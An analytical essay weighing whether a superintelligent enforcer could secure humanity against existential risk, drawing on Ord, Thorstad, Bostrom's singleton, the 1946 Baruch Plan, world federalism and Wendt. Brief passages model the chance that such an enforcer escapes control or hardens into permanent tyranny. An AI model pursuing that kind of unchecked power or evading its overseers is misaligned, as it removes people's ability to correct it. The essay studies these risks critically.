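# Superintelligence-Enforced Global Coordination as a Route to Existential Security

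## The idea of ending existential risk through enforcement

Superintelligence-enforced global coordination is a proposal to end humanity's exposure to catastrophes of its own making. An artificial intelligence far more capable than any human institution would watch for dangerous technology everywhere, stop people from using it, and hold states to agreements that no court or police force can impose on them today. Torres (2019) makes the case most directly in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*. Torres argues that new technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are giving small groups unprecedented offensive power, and that the same spread of power is weakening the states that would have to police those groups. Torres sees a world order run by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible escape.

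An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even if everyone under it stayed alive. Existential security is a condition in which total existential risk stays low indefinitely. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions in nearly every cognitive domain. An aligned AI is one that pursues the goals its legitimate overseers intend, including limits on its own power.

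No AI is a superintelligence as of October 2026. But METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that one model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision. Anthropic based that figure on a rating it made with its own models.

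### Why a constant risk accumulates

Suppose the chance of existential catastrophe is r in every century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1−r, two with probability (1−r)², and so on. The sum of these probabilities, (1−r)/r, is the expected number of further centuries that humanity completes. This is 5 centuries if r = 1/6 and 999 if r = 1/1000.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk up to 2100 at one in six. This is a considered judgement, and nobody can measure the real number. Ord does not expect the risk to stay at that level, and much of his book is about how to reduce it. But reducing it once is not enough. The forum post *What is existential security?* quotes his example of a world that cuts the risk to 1% per century and then stops trying to lower it. That world lasts 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time humanity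 has already existed. If each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), humanity has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The post adds that a constant risk could also achieve lasting security if it were small enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years is only about 1%.

So the standard is severe. An arrangement that makes the world much safer for a few generations does not meet it.

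*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows why it matters whether a reduction in risk lasts. It assigns each century of human existence the value v and assumes a constant risk r of existential catastrophe per century, which makes the value of the future v(1−r)/r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, but doesn't change the risk in later centuries, is then worth f times v, whatever the level of r. Even eliminating this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value, because the next century is as dangerous as before.

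A permanent reduction in risk does better, though by less than one might expect. Suppose existential risk is 20% per century and an institution permanently cuts it by nine tenths, to 2%. Humanity's expected future grows from 4 centuries to 49, a gain of 45 centuries. This would be an extraordinary political achievement, but the expected future would still be shorter than humanity's past.

What would make the future very long is a change of regime. The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad models it as N centuries at a high risk followed by an endless period at a low one. With a risk of 20% during the perils, he asks what it is worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth:

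| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The large values require both a short dangerous period and a later risk close to zero. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period, so how safe that period would be makes little difference.

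Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect such a drop, since the technologies that make the present dangerous are likely to have more powerful successors. He considers three answers and finds them all too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. The second is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued with an economic growth model in 2020. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who worry about existential risk mostly blame technology. He adds that it assumes societies allocate resources optimally, but countries have a strong incentive to let others provide a global public good like safety. The third answer is space settlement, which would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars would offer little protection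 against an engineered pathogen or a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad also considers political unity as part of his discussion of wisdom. He argues that if a country with 5% of the world's population merged with everyone else, it would care about twenty times as many people, so its reason to reduce existential risk would grow at most twentyfold. For the two most populous countries, which each hold over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. This seems right about motives, but it doesn't limit what an enforcer could do, because an enforcer changes what other actors can get away with, and that effect has no such ceiling.

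In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. Other people do rely on this argument. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's list of reasons to expect risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Several concern ordinary resilience, such as cheap detection of pathogens and local production that can regrow after a disruption. Two others are that aligned AI systems would block misaligned ones, and that the same AI police could enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years. An unchanging enforcer might be able to hold a risk near zero for that long. Thorstad's objections to the other routes make this one more important to the case for a long future, but they are not evidence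 that it would work.

### The break-even test

Building an enforcer is itself dangerous. Call q the one-off chance that the arrangement ends in existential disaster, whether because the system escapes control or because it hardens into a permanent tyranny. Suppose that if it does not, it removes all existential risk for T centuries. Humanity then survives those centuries with probability 1−q. Without the arrangement it survives them with probability (1−r)^T. The gamble is worth taking only if

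q < 1−(1−r)^T.

With r = 1% and T = 10, the right-hand side is about 9.6%. It moves a great deal with the inputs:

| Risk per century without the arrangement | Highest acceptable q, T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 1 in 6 | 16.7% | 83.8% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has a good estimate of q, the probability that building an enforcer causes an existential catastrophe. The nearest published figure is probably Ord's, which Torres reports in a later article. Ord puts the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. This is only loosely comparable to q because it covers unaligned AI in general, whether or not anybody tries to build an enforcer. AI also makes up more than half of Ord's total risk of one in six, and removing a danger that building the enforcer creates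 should not count as a benefit. Excluding AI leaves a risk of roughly 7% per century. If q is 10%, an enforcer that protected humanity for one century would add more risk than the 7% it removed, but one that lasted two centuries would remove 13.5%, more than it added. On these very rough numbers, whether an enforcer reduces risk overall depends on how long it lasts.

The test favors enforcement in several ways. It assumes the arrangement removes all the risk. If it only halves a risk of 1% per century, the acceptable q over ten centuries falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists neglecting background risk among the errors that inflate the value of reducing existential risk, along with focusing on cumulative risk when risk per period is the proper measure. Both warnings apply to this test. Its right-hand side is a cumulative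 figure, and an institution achieves that full reduction only if it works in every one of the T centuries.

The test also uses the wrong baseline, because it compares the enforcer with doing nothing. If ordinary treaties and better defences could bring the risk from 1% down to 0.2% per century, the enforcer would have only about 2% left to remove over ten centuries, and a q of 5% would be far too high. Waiting is another alternative. A century's delay adds a risk of about r, so delay is the better choice if more research could lower q by more than r.

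As the time horizon T grows, the acceptable q approaches 100% for any constant r above zero, so someone who cares about a long enough future can use the formula to justify almost any gamble. This is a reason to be suspicious of the formula when T is large. The formula also counts only survival. It gives the same score to a surviving world where people live freely and one where they live under permanent surveillance, and it does not account for whether anyone agreed to take the risk.

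### Bostrom's singleton

A world with an enforcer of this kind at the top is usually called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

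Under this definition, the agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another well enough, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it is a singleton. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

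A singleton could contain many different people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the faults of large human bureaucracies.

Every singleton can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's first example is arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war. He also lists a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone would have wanted to share, which the economist Robin Hanson modelled in 1998. A singleton set up in advance could stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead to seize vast resources. It could also change which traits and ways of life succeed, so that evolutionary pressures do not lead humanity to a dreadful outcome.

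Bostrom also lists drawbacks. If a state goes bad, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, better ideas may arrive from abroad, and flourishing neighbours may inspire reform. None of these correctives works when a singleton goes bad, because there are no societies outside it. A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a range of different societies alive within itself. Some kinds of singleton would add a costly layer of bureaucracy. Trying to create one by force against powerful opponents could be very dangerous, though trying to prevent one could also be dangerous. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, which is a separate claim from whether it would be good.

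Bostrom adds that a singleton with strong enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable. Existential security needs this stability, since only a lasting arrangement can keep the risk near zero, but the same stability would make a bad singleton an existential catastrophe rather than a long but temporary misfortune. Anyone who relies on it to make T large therefore has to include permanent tyrannies in q.

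### The argument in four premises

Put together from these sources, the case for enforcement by a superintelligence runs as follows:

1. Existential risk will persist by default, at a level that accumulates.
2. The cause is a pair of gaps in governance: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out catastrophic acts, and the world cannot reliably stop states.
3. Closing both gaps would bring the risk close to zero and keep it there.
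4. An aligned superintelligence could close them.

All four premises are disputed. Aschenbrenner's model and most of Shulman's list challenge the claim that risk persists by default, since they describe risk falling through wealth and better defences. Ord also suggests that there may be only a limited stock of new dangers to discover. Thorstad's doubts about a coming drop in risk support the claim, but his arithmetic reduces the value of any measure that doesn't eliminate nearly all the risk.

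*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) proposes that some future level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governance becomes much stronger. It identifies two gaps in governance, one in preventive policing and the other in global governance. This diagnosis is plausible for deliberate attacks and arms races, but it fits honest mistakes less well. Bostrom himself describes a case in which well-coordinated people adopt a technology in good faith and it destroys them through a danger nobody foresaw.

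That case also weakens the step from closing the gaps to near-zero risk, which looks like the shakiest of the four. Bostrom claims only that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilise "most" vulnerabilities. He also uses a lower threshold of harm, roughly the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. Stabilising most vulnerabilities would be a large benefit, but a risk that falls from 20% to 2% per century still ends in catastrophe after about fifty centuries on average, so existential security needs a stronger claim than his. He also does not conclude that the world should close the gaps. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, concedes that the same powers could entrench a despotism, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

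Torres treats a superintelligence as the only plausible enforcer because states are losing the ability to enforce their own laws. Bostrom is less sure that anything so powerful is necessary, and thinks states could already contain a considerable share of the threats from individuals by making full use of existing surveillance technology. Relying on a superintelligence also assumes that it is aligned, and leaves open whose orders it would follow. Shulman counts AI police among his reasons for optimism, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also discussed how hard it will be to prevent coups once the military and the police depend on AI.

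## The Baruch Plan and the world-government movement of the 1940s

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up and to place the most dangerous parts of every country's nuclear industry under an international authority. The proposal failed within about a year, but it is the closest precedent for ending a technological danger through global enforcement.

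The UN General Assembly had created an Atomic Energy Commission that January, with Stalin's agreement, and Washington needed a proposal to present to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the job to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed it to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, did the most to shape its thinking. After seven weeks the consultants produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

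### Why inspection would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme they had started with, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check. Peaceful and military programmes share most of the steps from mine to bomb, and a reactor built for power can also make plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what a government intended to do with a legal plant.

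The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such a job. One diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. They would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, were working. If governments still suspected one another despite the inspections, they would have a reason to start secret programmes.

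The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a warning sign, whatever its stated purpose. Spotting a prohibited operation is much easier than telling whether a lawful one is being misused.

International control was workable in theory because it could focus on uranium, the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process.

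Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out all dangerous activities itself. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the large reactors and separation plants (including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge), and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. The consultants wanted it to do this research because they thought an enforcer that stopped learning would soon fail to recognise new dangers.

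Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power from "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. If a country diverted the fuel from one such power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The denatured fuel had to come from dangerous reactors that also produced power, so about half of all atomic electricity would remain an international monopoly.

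Denaturing was the weak point of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. People questioned it as soon as the report was public, and within two weeks General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, had assembled a group of the project's scientists to reconsider how much safety it offered (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes denaturing as a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. The 1946 report itself admitted that the line between safe and dangerous would move, and made the Authority responsible for redrawing it.

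The report deliberately left open what would happen to a country that broke the rules, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes. The Authority would have no substantial army, and a UN guard would be little more than a token. States could quickly overrun the plants on their soil. The consultants therefore proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. By the standards of Bostrom's singleton, the Authority would hardly have been an enforcer. It would own the plants, and a seizure would warn other states, but those states would have to respond themselves.

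### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier with many friends in Congress, to present the American plan to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. His speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the report's Authority, its monopoly and the line between safe and dangerous work, but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". Baruch listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. He left the penalties to negotiation, though Zaidi and Dafoe take the plan to include the possibility of atomic attack.

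Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch wanted violators to have no veto in atomic matters because sanctions might have to come quickly. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months, or fewer if it had prepared in secret. This is a problem for the earlier report, which proposed spreading plants around the world to reassure everybody, because those plants would also shorten the time to a bomb for any host that turned on the others.

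The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones under the terms of the treaty, and give the Authority its full know-how only after a control system was operating effectively and punishments were in place.

This sequence is often blamed on Baruch, but the Acheson–Lilienthal report had already put control of raw materials first and expressly allowed American bomb production to continue after the Authority opened. Baruch's main addition was the demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. Zaidi and Dafoe make a version of the charge against him. They say his plan insisted on surveying Soviet resources first, which gave Washington a "hidden U.S. veto" because it could learn where Soviet uranium was and then walk away, having given up little. This describes the incentive fairly, but the earlier report's sequence also put control of raw materials before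 American disarmament.

It is not clear that removing the veto would have achieved anything. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann objected that if control broke down, cooperation in the UN would break down with it, and a veto would make little difference. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that the other signatories could act against a violator anyway, up to declaring war. The rule determined who could authorise force, but the force would still have had to come from the same few states.

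### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

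| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | International ownership of dangerous activities | The same, with penalties for violators | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| Who punishes | Left open | The UN, without a veto | Each state under its own law |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At a stage left to negotiation | After controls and penalties are working | Within three months |

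Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had the bomb, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone had shown that the checks worked. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians believe Moscow did not expect its plan to succeed and offered it largely for propaganda. They add that by mid-1946 the US administration was also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

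Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). Baruch still pressed for a vote, and on 31 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved his proposal ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. The historical account from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

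### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, so removing one would not have saved it. They concede that this is hard to test on a single case, and they had far less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American. Still, some of the proposed causes are more convincing than others.

The best contemporary witness on sequencing is Wallace, who wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. But no order of steps would have been neutral, because as long as only one side had bombs, somebody had to take the first irreversible step. A state cannot take back information it has disclosed, while a state that still has its bombs can always decide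 to keep them.

Soviet distrust of the proposed Authority was also well founded, at least as far as votes were concerned. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any such body would be "in reality, probably… American". The December vote supported his prediction, since every member except the Soviet Union and Poland sided with Washington. OSTI says the Soviet refusal to give up the veto played a large part in the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe call the veto strategically irrelevant, and they are surely right in the sense that it could not stop a war. But a veto is still worth having for a permanent minority in a body with the power to license industry and define offences.

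The deeper problem with inspection was that any check thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where the Soviet facilities were, and so what to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

The American monopoly discouraged agreement on both sides by giving Moscow a reason to catch up and Washington little reason to hurry. The US Army was shrinking fast, and the bomb seemed to make up for the size of the Soviet army. Officials also thought they had plenty of time. Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up soon, and one US war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956. Military planners knew so little about the US arsenal that in January 1946 they assumed 196 bombs were available,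 when the country had around seven.

Historians disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet atomic spying mattered. Katherine Sibley argues that it undermined trust, while Gregg Herken, on whose history Zaidi and Dafoe rely most, doubts that it changed much. The spying itself probably mattered more than its discovery, because it was already giving Moscow some of the knowledge that the plan offered in return for submitting to control.

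Domestic politics made agreement harder but was probably not decisive. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. American scientists, the strongest lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic programme at home. The historian Shane Maddock treats the Baruch Plan as an obvious propaganda ploy from the start. If he is right, domestic politics explains little of the plan's failure, because the offer was never sincere. The Acheson–Lilienthal group, at least, seems to have meant what it wrote.

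Zaidi and Dafoe report that after August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is a late recollection from an interested party, and it doesn't show that Stalin would still have refused if the Americans had disarmed. By Gromyko's account, his refusal rested partly on the belief that they never would.

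The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's personal files, most of which concern the last three months of the 1946 talks. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* concludes from such documents that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the Soviet position closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. That fits Zaidi and Dafoe's view better than the idea that a more tactful American negotiator could have saved the plan. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, but if the plan needed his death to succeed, it was not close to succeeding.

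### The movement for a world government

Many people thought the diplomats' goals were too modest. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had declared that preventing war was the only complete protection against the destructive use of science. Groves concluded from this that America should keep its bombs until an enforceable ban on war was possible, which he did not expect. The world federalists started from the same premise and concluded that the world should establish such a ban.

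The world-government movement's most widely read text was *The Anatomy of Peace* by the Hungarian-born publisher Emery Reves, which appeared in 1945, shortly before the bombing of Hiroshima. Reves argued that wars happen wherever sovereign groups meet with no law above them. Feudal lords and city states had fought until a higher authority took over their right to make war, and he thought nations would do the same. He argued that treaties could not solve the problem because they left nations sovereign, and that the new United Nations had the same flaw because it was an association of sovereign states.

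Albert Einstein endorsed the book. In *The Atlantic* in November 1945, he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and commit their military strength to it. He admitted he feared such a government might become a tyranny, but feared another war more. The Soviet Union was the only one of the three without the secret of the bomb, so he suggested that it write the first draft of the constitution. He thought this might ease its distrust, but nobody in power took up the idea.

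For a few years the movement had wide support in the United States. In an August 1946 Gallup poll, 54% of Americans said the UN should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including their own, and 24% said it should not. Several federalist groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists, which had about 47,000 members at its peak in 1949. That June, supporters in Congress introduced House Concurrent Resolution 64, which would have made it a fundamental objective of US foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation. More than a hundred representatives sponsored it, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. About twenty state legislatures passed resolutions of their own.

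The federalists never agreed on how much government they wanted. The United World Federalists wanted a federation with limited powers, enough to disarm states and keep the peace. A committee at the University of Chicago under Robert Hutchins, the university's head, thought peace was impossible without justice, and in 1948 it published its draft of a far more ambitious constitution. A Federal Convention, with one delegate for every million people, would elect a president and nominate candidates for a legislature. A small Chamber of Guardians would control the armed forces, and a Tribune of the People would speak for minorities. The draft is a serious attempt to restrain an all-powerful government from within, but it included no plan for getting Stalin or the US Senate to ratify it.

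By about 1950 the movement was collapsing. In 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists had answered Einstein in an open letter, calling world government a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. They were repeating Skobeltsyn's objection but applying it to the whole idea. From 1949 the North Atlantic alliance gave Americans a different kind of security, and in June 1950 the Korean War began. Anti-communist campaigners attacked the federalists as disloyal, and members left. Many state legislatures rescinded their resolutions, and House Concurrent Resolution 64 never passed.

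The polls showed real support, but only for world government in the abstract. The version actually on offer would have required the United States to share control of its forces with the Soviet Union, and support disappeared once people understood this.

### Russell's argument for coercion

In the years after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, at other times a well-known pacifist, argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to press an unwilling Soviet Union into an international authority, under threat of war. He reasoned that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war, and that a world authority with a monopoly on the most powerful weapons would prevent it. In his view, only the United States could force the creation of such an authority, and only until the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so the threat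 had to come soon.

Accounts differ on how far Russell went. Zaidi and Dafoe describe him as calling for a threat of war, but also quote a listener who remembered him advocating an attack. Russell told the BBC in 1959 that he had expected the Russians to give way, but he accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called, so the difference between threat and attack matters less than it seems.

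Several American generals also favoured force, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to the Soviet Union that it accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic facilities.

The practical objection is that the United States could not have carried out the threat without unacceptable losses. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, with poor means of assembling and delivering them. It did not know where the Soviet facilities were. Zaidi and Dafoe give crude estimates of the toll of a general war: Soviet occupation of Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year, millions of Soviet deaths, and hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths among America's allies. The arsenal was growing, but so was the Soviet programme, so the United States had the fewest bombs when the Soviet Union was furthest from building its own.

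Russell's first premise has not held up well either. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war that he thought history made certain. The risk may still have been frighteningly high, since they could have avoided war by luck, but it was less than certain. If war were certain, almost any enforcer would pass the break-even test.

A Soviet government that joined under an ultimatum would have had strong reasons to cheat, and the authority would have needed to police it indefinitely. Talk of preventive war also made voluntary agreement harder, because a state that reads calls to bomb its laboratories will not tell foreign inspectors where they are.

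### Creating an enforcer when one party already leads

Some of the causes of the 1946 failure were specific to the period, but the problem of the leading state's position seems more general. The leading state can offer the most but has the least reason to do so. It will want to keep its advantage until the new system works, and other states will see the system as favoring the leader in the meantime. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a bargain would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equal in both conventional and nuclear forces. That may well be right, but the two countries reached nuclear parity only through the arms race that the bargain was supposed to prevent.

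Leaders are also bad at judging how long they will stay ahead. The American monopoly ended in 1949, seven years earlier than that war plan assumed. Leaders who expect a long lead will see no need to make concessions, but if they think it is about to end, they may argue, as Russell did, for threatening war while they still have it.

People who write about AI have drawn quite different lessons from the plan's failure. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes it to show that states resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. This is true, but it makes the Soviet refusal sound like pride, when Moscow had concrete reasons to fear the inspectors. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly, and points to the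 much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, five years after the UN commission was dissolved. The agency was feasible, but it clearly did not do what the Authority was meant to do, since the two superpowers had more than 10,000 bombs by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn against relying on the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Private companies develop most AI, the knowledge is widely held, and AI has no obvious equivalent of uranium, which could be controlled with little disruption to anything else. They also point out that nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is sure it can retaliate after an attack, while no similar limit is in sight for AI. If that is right, a leader in AI has more to lose by sharing than Truman did, and those behind have more to fear from catching up late.

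The 1946 consultants wanted every major power to have atomic plants on its own soil, so that nobody would be helpless if their Authority failed. This safeguard seems to have no equivalent for a superintelligence strong enough to enforce rules against every state. If a government that was behind in AI joined and later found that the leading state controlled the system, it would have nothing comparable to seize.

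## Is a world state inevitable?

The federalists of the 1940s wanted people to choose a world government, but some scholars of international relations think one may arrive even if nobody campaigns for it. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes the subject's return to mainstream scholarship and singles out Alexander Wendt, "perhaps now America's most influential" theorist in the field, who had called a world government inevitable. If he is right, humanity can choose only what kind of world state to have and how soon. But whether a world state is inevitable is a separate question from whether it would be good, so the prediction needs its own evidence.

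### Hobbes and the bomb

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government should submit to one because even the weak can kill the strong, so anyone who fears death does better under a common power that keeps order. He did not think that states, which also have no government above them, should submit to one too. Scholars call this condition anarchy, and states can put up with it because a state is much harder to destroy than a person is to kill.

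Nuclear weapons weaken that reply. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) relies here on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compares states before the bomb to billiard balls and states after it to eggs. Missiles cross frontiers easily, and a determined attacker can destroy a country in one blow. Deudney argues that more destructive weapons make it sensible to organise security on a larger scale. Gunpowder and artillery helped strong states absorb weak ones, and nuclear weapons now leave even the strongest unable to protect their own people. But he argues only that integration is probable. In his theory, new weapons come from outside the system of states, and states may fail to build an institution even when it would serve them.

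The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised two difficulties in 1987. The first is deterrence. A state that attacks a nuclear power cannot expect to survive the retaliation, so governments may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. The second is that Hobbes was explaining why people should obey an existing government. He gives suspicious parties no way to create one, since each is safer if the others disarm first. Baruch and Gromyko reached roughly this impasse in 1946. Even if the parties did create a government, its soldiers and police would all be armed and could threaten one another, with no higher power to restrain them. Wendt accepts both points and concludes that fear of destruction cannot produce a world state by itself.

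### The struggle for recognition

Wendt thinks the argument from fear lacks an account of how people come to identify with a larger group, and he takes one from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People want physical security, but they also want recognition, which means that others accept them as having a standing that limits how they may be treated. They will sometimes die for it, as revolutionaries do. Recognition gained by force does not satisfy even the winner, because a master who thinks his slave is worthless cannot value the slave's esteem. Wendt infers that unequal orders are hard to hold together and fail in the long run, while parties that recognise each other as equals gradually come to think of themselves as "we".

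Anarchy lets groups pursue recognition through war, and it also makes war more destructive. A state with no protector has to arm itself, and its neighbours respond. When one state develops a better weapon, the others must copy it or risk defeat. Wendt's main change to Deudney's theory is that competition between states itself produces the destructive technology, so the pressure towards larger units never eases. As war becomes more destructive, refusing to recognise a rival becomes more dangerous.

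Wendt then describes five stages. Each of the first four solves a problem left by the previous stage and has its own weakness.

| Stage | What members accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing: every other state is an enemy | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals exhaust each other |
| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though limited war is still legitimate | War grows costlier, and citizens do not want to die in it |
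| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes, and the standing of foreigners as individuals | Nobody has a duty to help the victim of an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend every member | A member can leave, rearm, or withdraw its recognition |
| World state | A common authority with the power to enforce recognition | Wendt expects it to last, barring outside shocks |

The stages follow a logical order, but history may skip some or slide back. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, their subjects would either have broken up the empire, restarting the process, or won equal recognition, completing it.

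His world state could be quite limited. It would need a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but countries could keep their own armies and run their own economies and local politics. It would not need a single leader or a UN army. He says a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify.

The last step is the hardest, because great powers have the most to lose. Wendt expects small states and individuals to keep demanding enforceable recognition, and destructive weapons to spread until great powers can no longer ignore those demands. His examples are North Korea and al-Qaeda. Smaller states might also federate into new great powers. Eventually, he thinks, a rational great power will prefer binding law to a world of growing threats. This argument is less convincing than those for the earlier steps. A great power could respond by trying to stop the weapons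 from spreading, and someone who expects anarchy to continue would also predict that states might federate to balance the United States.

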